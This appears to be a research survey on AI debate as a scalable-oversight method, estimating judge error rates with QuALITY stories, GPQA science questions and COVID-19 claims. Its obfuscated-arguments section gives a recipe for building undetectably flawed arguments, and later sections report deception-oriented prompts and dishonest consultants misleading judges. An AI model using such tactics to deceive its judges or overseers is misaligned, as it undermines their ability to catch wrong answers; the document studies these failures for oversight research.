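# Estimating how often AI debate fails by using questions with verified answers

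## AI debate, obfuscated arguments and the error rate to be estimated

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily answer. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a judge who knows less or reasons less well than they do decides which is right. The judge may be a person or another AI system. Developers would use the verdict mainly for training, rewarding the winner and penalizing the loser, so that over many rounds both systems learn to argue in whatever way wins. Whether they learn to argue honestly depends on how often the judge picks the wrong side. Researchers estimate this error rate by running debates on questions whose answers they know. The main doubt about their estimates is that obfuscated arguments, which have flaws nobody can locate, may be rare on these questions but common on the ones for which developers want debate.

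### How a debate runs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Two debaters see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the system's opening answer. In that case, the judge's mistakes do harm by rewarding wrong answers during training.

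Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only this last point, not every beach and air fare. The full case for either destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one path through it. If both debaters are strong and each steers towards the other's weakest point, the result on that path is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice who cannot evaluate any of the moves can still count the final score and see which professional won.

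*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a case closer to the intended use. One debater writes a large change to a piece of software and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to a call to a software library, then to the library's documentation, and finally to which version of the library the production system runs. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

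AI debate depends on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues state as their central claim. They treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in one setting and fail in another.

### Consultancy and other comparisons

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little without a baseline. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which the judge hears one adviser and no opponent. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had the adviser argue for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half. They doubled the adviser's word allowance so that a round contained as much argument as a round of debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. A model trained this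 way learns only to sound right if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones.

Later experiments change both arrangements. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses proposer-critic debate, in which a proposer works out its own answer and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge rules the answer correct or incorrect. Without the critic, this becomes open consultancy. The change affects how to interpret error rates, because every debate has an advocate for a wrong answer when experimenters assign the sides, but a proposer defends a wrong answer only when it makes a mistake. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate has seen the other's. Comparing this with debate isolates the effect of refutation. Many experiments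 also include direct answering, where the judge gets no help, which indicates how hard the questions were.

### Obfuscated arguments

The theoretical case for debate assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues proved that, if such debaters play optimally, a judge limited to quick calculations can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks the answers of a single system can do this only for problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify.

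Counting primes shows why debate is powerful. Alice states how many primes there are below some very large number *x*, and how many below *x*/2. If her total is wrong, her count for the lower or upper half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice divides that half in two, Bob chooses again, and so on until one number remains and the judge checks whether it is prime. This works because Bob can always locate the error. A real debater has limited computing power, and may know that a total is wrong without knowing which half contains the error.

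Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that this gap is easy to exploit. In their tests, people played all the roles and debated physics problems, and dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They define an obfuscated argument as one whose conclusion both debaters know is wrong, but whose flaws neither can locate. A few flawed steps make the argument invalid, but it has so many steps that any simple search will probably miss them. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being false.

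A dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument of similar size. Barnes and Christiano therefore add the condition that the honest debater cannot convince the judge that a critic would have found a flaw in the sound argument if it had one. When this holds, the two cases look much the same to the judge. In both, the argument is long and complicated, one debater thinks the risk of an error is low enough to trust it, and the other thinks the risk is too high. Spot checks hardly help, because the judge would find every step correct in the sound argument and almost every step correct in the obfuscated one.

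An obfuscated argument differs from an ordinary lie because the dishonest debater does not know where the flaw is either. Irving and colleagues had suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which would make intentional lies trivial to discover. With an obfuscated argument, this would reveal only that the conclusion is false, which the opponent already knows.

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for building one:

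1. Start with the answer to defend, true or not.
2. Pick a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should have enough substance that, if it is false and the judge accepts it anyway, it lends real support to the answer.
3. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer.
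4. Repeat the procedure many times.

Either the debater ends up defending something true, or it collects false claims that it may now assume, and a false answer follows easily from them. The 50% probability hides the flaw because it gives the opponent no reason to prefer attacking the sub-claim or the inference from it to the answer. The opponent would attack the sub-claim if it were obviously false, and the inference if the sub-claim were obviously true.

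Formal logic gives an exact recipe for defending a false claim *F*. The debater chooses a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*". Because *F* is false, the implication is false if *A* is true and true if *A* is false. Exactly one of the two assertions is therefore wrong, and identifying it requires knowing whether *A* is true. The debater can divide each assertion again in the same way, using a new statement each time. Ten rounds give 1,024 assertions, of which one is false.

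### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers, to illustrate the problem. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody is known to have found. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater runs a primality test, which quickly determines whether a number is prime without finding its factors. The result is that RSA-2048 is not prime, and the debater gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above *X*, so it has none at all. This debater chooses *X* so that the two claims look about equally probable.

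At least one of those claims is false, and the honest debater knows it. To win, it has to point to the false claim, then to the false part of that claim, and so on until the range is small enough for the judge to test by division. The first round is easy. A product of two different primes has one factor below its square root and one above, so wherever *X* lies, a debater can identify a claim that is certainly false. After that, the honest debater has to guess. Once the dispute has moved to the numbers below the square root, there is only one factor to find, and with each further division neither side knows which part contains it. The square root of RSA-2048 has 1,024 bits, so finding the factor by repeatedly halving the range would take about a thousand correct choices in a row, and a debater that could make those choices reliably could factor RSA-2048.

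Dividing the range into many small pieces at once does not help either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) restates the example with a long list of intervals, each of which supposedly contains no factor. At most two entries are false, and the opponent has to check them all.

The example needs a number that nobody can factor. RSA-2048 still qualifies, although AI has brought the size of numbers that can be factored closer to it. In September 2026, Weis used Claude to factor an 896-bit number (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). Two months later, AI agents at Google DeepMind made attacks on 1,024-bit keys cheaper, but keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). At the end of November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim to have cracked RSA-2048, but *BSI Reviews Unproven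 RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) reported no public evidence for it.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this argument would defeat debate in practice, because the two sides' cases look too different. The honest debater could explain that errors in a primality proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number, so failing to find an error is some evidence that the proof is correct. The proof is also short enough to check in full, unlike the list of intervals. They worry more about subjects where the honest argument is itself long and delicate, and they point to mathematical proofs that experts believed for years before someone found the mistake.

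Theorists have since found partial remedies. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the opponent assigns a probability to each sub-claim instead of having to find the flaw, and the other debater must show that one of those probabilities is wrong. If neither can locate the error, the argument fails. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, reach stronger guarantees with a simpler rule, under which a debater whose argument is too sensitive to small errors loses if the opponent objects to it. In their example, Alice argues for a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If she lies and says that two thirds of them do, at least a sixth of all her sub-claims must be false, and Bob has a one in four chance of finding a false one by checking one of the papers she cites at random. If she says that 50 of the 99 do, one bad paper could overturn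 the result and Bob would have to check all 50, but he can win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive.

The drawback is that a fragile argument loses even when it is correct. The judge makes fewer false acceptances, where it accepts a wrong answer, but more false rejections, where it rejects a right one. Obfuscation therefore still limits what debate can settle when neither side has a robust argument.

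### Measuring error where the answer is known

It is hard to observe how often judges go wrong on the questions that matter. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that people, by definition, struggle to evaluate performance on tasks that call for this kind of oversight. A judge misled by an obfuscated argument may return as confident a verdict as one who has followed a sound argument, so the two look alike without an answer key.

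In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe target questions of this kind in AI safety research. They call proving a theorem a crisp task, because experts reliably agree on whether the result is correct. Deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a new model is a fuzzy task, where human judgment can be systematically wrong. Training a system to win approval makes this worse, because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that performance on fuzzy tasks has to be predicted from performance on easier ones.

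Experiments on debate estimate the error rate indirectly, using questions with verified answers. Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, as a stand-in for better reasoning. The general design is called sandwiching, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) developed into a research programme. The AI system sits between a judge who knows less than it does and experts who can identify the right answer afterwards. The experimenter counts the judge's wrong verdicts and uses the resulting error rate as an estimate for questions that no expert can settle.

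Carrying the figure over in this way assumes that judges go wrong about as often, and for much the same reasons, on both kinds of question. Obfuscated arguments are an obvious way for that to fail. Let *o* be the share of debates in which one appears, *b* the judge's error rate in those debates, and *a* the error rate in all the others, where judges make more ordinary mistakes such as clinging to a prior belief. The overall error rate is then

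(1 − *o*) × *a* + *o* × *b*.

If *a* were 10% and *b* were 50%, to use invented figures, the error rate would be 10.8% on test questions where obfuscated arguments appear in 2% of debates, and 26% on target questions where they appear in 40%. An experimenter who measured the test rate correctly and applied it to the target questions would underestimate their error rate by a factor of more than two.

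Much therefore depends on what makes the test questions checkable, and "checkable" can mean at least three things. The experimenter may know the answer from something other than the debate. A computer may be able to test an answer, for example by running a program against a set of tests, or by multiplying the two primes that Weis found and confirming that the product is RSA-896. Or the judge may be able to settle the individual steps on which the debaters disagree.

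A computer can sometimes test the answer to a question quickly even though a judge cannot check the arguments about it. The standard example of an obfuscated argument concerns whether RSA-2048 is prime. The number is known not to be prime, and an ordinary computer can confirm this almost at once, but no judge can settle whether it has a factor in a given large interval. The reverse may be true of a question about a character's motives in a short story. No program can test the answer, but a judge can read a quoted line and see whether it supports a debater's claim.

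The judge's ability to settle steps matters most for obfuscation, because a false argument survives when the debaters cannot narrow the dispute to a step that exposes it. An answer key gives the experimenter the answers, but even an error-free key does not show whether the arguments on those questions break down into steps that a judge can settle.

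## Reading comprehension with a passage the judge cannot see

Researchers have most often tested debate on questions about short stories. Both debaters read the whole story, but the judge sees only the question, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they choose to reveal. The debaters therefore know far more than the judge, even if all of them reason equally well. Software marks the quotations that match the text, so a debater can quote selectively but cannot pass off an invented line as genuine. The experimenter can score the verdict because careful readers of the story have already agreed on the answer.

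A researcher who worked on the human debate experiments at New York University said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that repeatable tests of this kind of oversight are hard to build, and that long stories are a common substitute. In tests that use a story, the expert that sandwiching requires is someone who has read it.

### The QuALITY dataset

Most of these experiments use questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts, most of them out-of-copyright science fiction stories. The texts average about 5,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, many of whom had taught or studied literature, to read the texts in full and write ten questions about each, with four answer options per question.

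Two groups of readers then tried every question. Five people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another 5 seconds to choose an answer. Three to five others read the whole text without a time limit, and also reported whether the question had a single best answer and which wrong option was the most tempting. The majority answer went into the answer key. The writers earned a bonus when the untimed readers got a question right but the timed readers did not.

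The hard subset is the 3,360 questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong. To estimate how well people can do, Pang and colleagues gave a sample of questions to new readers with no time limit. Their majority answer matched the key on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the easy ones. Debate researchers usually filter the hard subset again, keeping only questions that every unhurried reader answered correctly. They then reduce the four options to two, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Careful readers agree on the answers to the resulting questions, but a quick search of the text usually fails to find those answers.

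### Early experiments in which judges could consult the story

The first debate experiments on QuALITY found no benefit, but they did not completely hide the story from judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had 14 professional writers argue for right and wrong answers in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three extracts from the story. They gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds with the story, the extracts and the arguments. Other judgments used the story alone, or the story and extracts without the arguments.

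The extracts improved judges' accuracy, but adding the arguments did not. On the roughly half of questions where the wrong option had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with extracts, and 71.7% with extracts and arguments. Of the 91 workers surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

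The writers had worked independently, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in a false argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments to test whether rebuttal would help. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that had captured some people. The right answer was to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want captives undamaged. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and it quoted the ship: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you."

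Sixteen judges, the best half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could again look at the story. Without arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.1%, and abstained on the rest. With arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4%. Adding counter-arguments barely changed these figures, to 72.2% and 20.7%. The differences were not statistically significant. When the scoring gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, they were wrong about 13% of the time with or without arguments.

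### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story. They recruited 19 people to act as both debaters and judges: 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student trained in Jewish legal argument. They dropped questions that, according to the original readers, needed only a sentence or two of context, because a debater might settle those with a single quotation.

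Each session began with the judge stating how likely each answer was. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and then took turns. A turn could contain up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation, and the average story had 27,700. After each round the judge gave new probabilities and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

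where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once and calls it even scores −1. After two extra rounds, a judge who gives the right answer 90% scores about −0.25, and one who gives it 10% scores about −3.4. The logarithm makes honest probabilities the best policy, and the small charge for each round discourages judges from prolonging a debate until they have read most of the story in quotations.

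Judges reached the wrong verdict in 16% of 154 human debates and 26% of 96 human consultancies, which have no opponent. Each rate is based on about 25 wrong verdicts, and the difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and revealed about 3.5% of the story, while consultancies averaged 4.0 rounds and revealed 5.8%, too little in either case for judges to work out the plot themselves.

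Dishonest consultants explain much of the difference. They deceived the judge 40% of the time, because they could leave out lines that contradicted them and no opponent was there to quote those lines. Results also varied widely between judges. The two best judges made no mistakes in a combined 36 human debates, and every judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

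The comparison is not perfectly controlled. Michael and colleagues started collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy condition only in June, and the group of debaters changed over those months. They checked their analysis with partial controls. The ten-point difference is good evidence that an opponent helps, but its exact size is uncertain.

The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Human judges were right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies. GPT-4 argued poorly and was even worse at deceiving judges. About a third of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. As a consultant, it was less convincing than people when it argued for the right answer, and judges chose correctly 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. An error rate measured with such a clumsy dishonest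 consultant is weak evidence of what a skilled one could achieve.

### AI debaters become more persuasive

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) used versions of Claude 2 as both debaters and judge on 500 QuALITY questions. Earlier models had struggled to sustain several rounds of debate, so each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's. Before any debate training, the judge was right 73.1% of the time. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers was right 67.2% of the time, so the arguments added only about six percentage points.

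Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) obtained much larger gains in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their main debater was GPT-4-Turbo. At each turn it wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another copy of the model, which had not seen the story, picked the most persuasive. Debates ran for three rounds with at most 150 words per argument, and consultants could write twice as much. In the final human test, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The table compares the judges' accuracy in these experiments.

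| Experiment | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters and judges | not measured | 74% | 84% | not measured |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters, human judges | not measured | 80% | 78% | not measured |
| Radhakrishnan, AI debaters and judge | 67% | not measured | 73% | not measured |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | not measured |
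| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters and judge | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

With human judges, debate beat consultancy by ten points, the same margin as with the human debaters in New York. With AI judges the margin was 22 points, but this overstates the opponent's contribution, because the AI judge was too ready to accept the consultant's answer. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, it accepted that answer about 90% of the time. A judge that always accepted it would score exactly 50%, since half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer.

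To see what happens as debaters improve, Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament among 20 versions of the debaters, rated each one by how often it won, and then had copies of the same debater argue against each other. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. They were less accurate with more persuasive consultants, because persuasiveness helped consultants most when they argued for the wrong answer. These results are encouraging for debate, but they cover only the range of skill these models had in 2024, on questions where debaters could support their claims with verified quotations.

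*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the design on QuALITY and two other datasets, all with articles hidden from the judge, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. Debate again beat both consultancy and answering without the article, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, which did no better with debate than alone.

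In another comparison, the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. It chose correctly on 88% of the questions, and judges were more accurate with consultancy than with debate because they tended to agree with the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In the matching debates, judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice and somewhat worse at accepting a right one. Which method has the lower error rate therefore depends on how often the AI system is wrong.

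In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) kept the story hidden from the judge but changed the debaters' instructions. They started with 35 short prompts for Qwen 2.5 models, grouped into families such as rationality, emotional appeal and deception. Over 20 generations, they discarded the losing prompts and had a model write variations on the winners. Prompts that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.892 for the smallest model.

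That correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. It comes from a run with ten questions, and the researchers deliberately kept one family of prompts bad, which would strengthen any link between winning and accuracy. The questions were probably easier too, because Reedi and colleagues used the next wrong option in the list instead of the most tempting one. In another run, the deception family overtook the rationality family in the last two generations. Although persuasion and accuracy rose together in these experiments, honest tactics may not always win.

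Other researchers have used hidden stories to train debaters, as in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Some 2026 experiments dropped the hidden story to study differences in ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) kept the same debater throughout and measured each judge's accuracy on the relevant topics before the debate.

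### Where the judge starts

Hiding the story is useful mainly because it leaves the judge with little besides the debate to go on. In the New York experiment, judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% before 91% of the debates. Judges have no settled opinion about the motives of a character in an obscure story from the 1950s, so a wrong verdict usually results from something in the debate, such as a missed quotation or a misleading argument, rather than from a prior belief. On a question about medicine or politics, an experimenter would have trouble telling which of these caused the error.

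Judges who feel unsure may still guess better than chance. Given only the question and the two answers, Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 60% of the time, and their Claude 2 judge was right 67% of the time. The wording of the options can hint at the right answer. AI judges may also remember the stories, which are freely available online and, as Michael and colleagues warn, were probably in GPT-4's training data. Direct answering is therefore an important baseline even here. An error rate of 25% after a debate is half what it would have been if the judge had been guessing at random, but only a quarter lower if the judge would otherwise have been wrong a third of the time.

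### Quotations and judges who can read the story

The design tests whether debaters can show the judge the right evidence, more than whether the judge can follow difficult reasoning. Khan and colleagues separated the two by running debates with quotations only, arguments only, and both. AI judges were most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only. Without verified text, a dishonest debater could make up a version of the story in which its answer was true. Free argument helped the side that was wrong even when it appeared alongside quotations. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they based their decisions mostly on quotations.

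Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the honest debater had often overlooked a quotation from the story that clearly proved its answer or disproved its opponent's claim. More careful searching would fix this kind of error, but it would not defeat an obfuscated argument. Some answers depend on inferences that no single line supports, but even then both debaters in these experiments can read all the relevant evidence, which is only a few thousand words long.

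Debate looks much less useful once the judge can read the story. The AI judge of Khan and colleagues was right 92.5% of the time when it read the text itself and 75.6% when it judged a debate, so reading cut its error rate from about 24% to 7.5%. They express the benefit of debate as the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

(accuracy with debate − accuracy with no help) ÷ (accuracy with the story − accuracy with no help).

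By this measure, debate achieved about 60%. Kenton and colleagues found the same order when they combined their three datasets, with every judge, including the weakest, doing best when it simply read the article.

These comparisons show that reading the story is better than judging a debate about it, but they don't measure how much a debate helps someone who can also read the story. Parrish and colleagues came closest to testing that. Their judges could consult the story for a few minutes, and their accuracy was about 2 points lower with arguments than without. For the AI judge that could not see the story, debate raised accuracy by 28 points. The judges, debaters and time limits all differed, so the 30-point difference is only a rough guide to the effect of hiding the text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* concludes that some of the gains in hidden-story experiments come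 from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

This matters because a future AI system may have an advantage over its judge that giving the judge a document would not remove. Kenton and colleagues argue that the gap between debaters and judge should come from differences in ability, such as mathematical reasoning, as well as from access to information. Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debates in which nothing was hidden from the judge. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, debate did worse than direct answering or similar methods on nine of ten benchmarks. Debate also did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2. They suggest that a judge who already knows the subject can ignore the debate, while one who has not seen the story has to rely on it.

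Another reason they chose long stories is that a story offers enough material to make a plausible case for either side. On many factual and mathematical questions, models trained to be honest gave up when told to defend a wrong answer, or pointed out the mistake in their own argument. If the dishonest debater concedes, the judge's error rate falls even though the judge never had to resist a good argument for a wrong answer.

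## Science questions and claims checked by experts

A judge could read an unfamiliar short story in an hour but could not learn graduate chemistry that quickly. Specialist questions are therefore a closer stand-in for supervising an AI system that knows more and reasons better than its judge. Experimenters can still score the verdicts as long as specialists agree on the answers. However, judges may partly remember the subject, hold firm views about it, or trust whatever an AI system tells them, all of which affect the error rate.

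### How specialists wrote and tested GPQA

The best-known set of such questions is GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Its main set has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each. People who had a doctorate in the field, or were working towards one, wrote the questions and explained the right answers. A second specialist tried each question and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a third specialist tried the new version. Three people with similar training in other fields then attempted each question. They could search the web but not use AI assistants, and averaged more than half an hour per question.

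The specialists were right 65% of the time, or 74% after leaving out clear mistakes that they recognised in hindsight. The outsiders were right 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Many researchers use a subset called Diamond, which has 198 questions that the specialists generally answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong.

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out. Leading models passed 90% on its Diamond subset in late 2025, and by late 2026 the subset is so easy that it no longer distinguishes the strongest models. This makes GPQA more useful for debate experiments, which need debaters who know the answer and a judge who does not. Current models debating in front of a layperson meet this requirement, but an AI judge meets it only if the experimenter deliberately picks a weak model.

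### The same questions with and without a hidden explanation

Kenton and colleagues used GPQA in the widest of the early comparisons, when models were much weaker. They set nine tasks, with 128 questions from each:

- Three tasks hid a text from the judge. These were QuALITY, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a modified GPQA.
- Five hid nothing. These were the original GPQA, school and college exam questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, school mathematics and logic puzzles.
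- One used college-level questions with images, which both the debaters and the judge could see.

Every question had two options. Where a dataset offered more, Kenton and colleagues generally kept the right answer and a random wrong one, which is probably easier to reject than the most tempting wrong answer. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds, each writing its argument without seeing the other's argument for that round.

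Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, whether or not there was a hidden text. The comparison with direct answering was less favourable:

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, text hidden | Debate compared with direct answering, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
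| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. Debate helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro slightly or not at all when nothing was hidden from them. On the questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly. One possible reason for these weak results is that developers train models mainly to answer questions and less to judge debates.

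GPQA can be used with or without a hidden text. In the version with one, the debaters can read and quote a specialist's explanation of the right answer, while the judge sees only the parts they quote. In the original version, neither the debaters nor the judge have the explanation. Both versions use the same questions and answer key, so comparing them shows how much the results depend on the debaters having the explanation.

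Unlike a short story, which usually contains something either debater can use, the hidden text here is a specialist's explanation written to justify one of the two answers. The honest debater can copy out the proof, while the dishonest debater has to quote it out of context. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes GPQA much simpler. Without the explanation, the honest debater has to work out the science for itself, which models in 2024 often could not do. A wrong verdict on the original GPQA may therefore mean that the judge failed to follow a good argument, or that the honest debater never had one. Providing the explanation mostly removes the second possibility, but it also shifts the task from testing reasoning towards testing quotation. The significance tests pool GPQA with the other tasks of each type, so they do not show how large the difference is on GPQA alone.

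Judges seem to have gained little from the debaters' rebuttals, which are supposed to make debate work. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference to accuracy, even though the debaters wrote simultaneously and so could not rebut each other in a one-round debate. Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict did not help, and often made them less accurate. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts on the tasks with hidden texts, but there was little sign of this on the other tasks.

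Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with consultancy when the model defended the answer it would have chosen. The model chose correctly on 84% of the questions with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images. As with hidden texts, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices in debate than in consultancy, but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

These two effects do not count equally. If the model is right 84% of the time, the judge's error rate is

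0.84 × (share of right choices rejected) + 0.16 × (share of wrong choices accepted).

Each extra percentage point of false rejections cancels out a drop of more than five points in false acceptances. On the tasks with nothing hidden, the strongest judge was about as accurate with debate as with consultancy, and weaker judges were less accurate with debate. A developer who mainly worries about rewarding wrong answers might still prefer debate.

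### Human judges and little-known science

All of those judges were AI models. Michael and colleagues used human judges who had no opinion about the stories they were asked about, and warned that debate might work differently on questions that are politically charged or draw on a large body of scientific knowledge. Two later experiments tested human judges on material closer to such questions.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and pictures of black holes. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement is that the Joint European Torus, an experimental fusion reactor, produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained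 fusion energy, and the false one is that it never sustained a fusion reaction. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

The researchers analysed responses from 507 people, each of whom took part in one of five conditions. The main result comes from 92 people who chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028), as 19 people changed from the wrong statement to the right one and four changed the other way. The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is not clearly better than guessing, because with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%.

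Consultancy, in which people questioned a single adviser, did not improve accuracy. Among the 80 people in that group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate and consultancy groups finished nine points apart, which could easily be chance in groups this small. The debate group had also started ten points lower and had more room to improve. In two other conditions, people read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. After reading, their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one condition and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests.

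The error rate depended heavily on what judges believed before the debate. Carro and colleagues first asked each judge about the general topic, for example whether anyone had achieved controlled fusion, and kept the numbers who were right and wrong roughly equal. After the debate, the error rate was 30% among judges who had been right about the general topic and 56% among those who had been wrong. The overall error rate of 42% would have been different with a different mix of judges.

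AI judges already knew most of the facts, so debate helped them less and sometimes misled them. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which is not quite statistically significant, and that of the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed models to hold a false belief about the topic, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. These judges had been told both to stay in character and to change their minds if given strong reasons, so some of their errors may come from staying in character.

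### Claims on which judges already have views

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong opinions. The claims came from a dataset that experts had labeled by checking journal articles. One claim is that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. This is true, but someone who trusts official advice on masks could easily reject it by assuming that any criticism of masks is false.

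Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people and selected 68 as judges: 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines did not work. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite real web pages, including misinformation that the researchers had collected to support the false side. Judges could ask questions but could not read the sources.

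Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, leaving an error rate of about 30%. Across 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. In the 230 consultancies where the consultant argued for the false side, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant about 63% of the time. In an earlier study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time.

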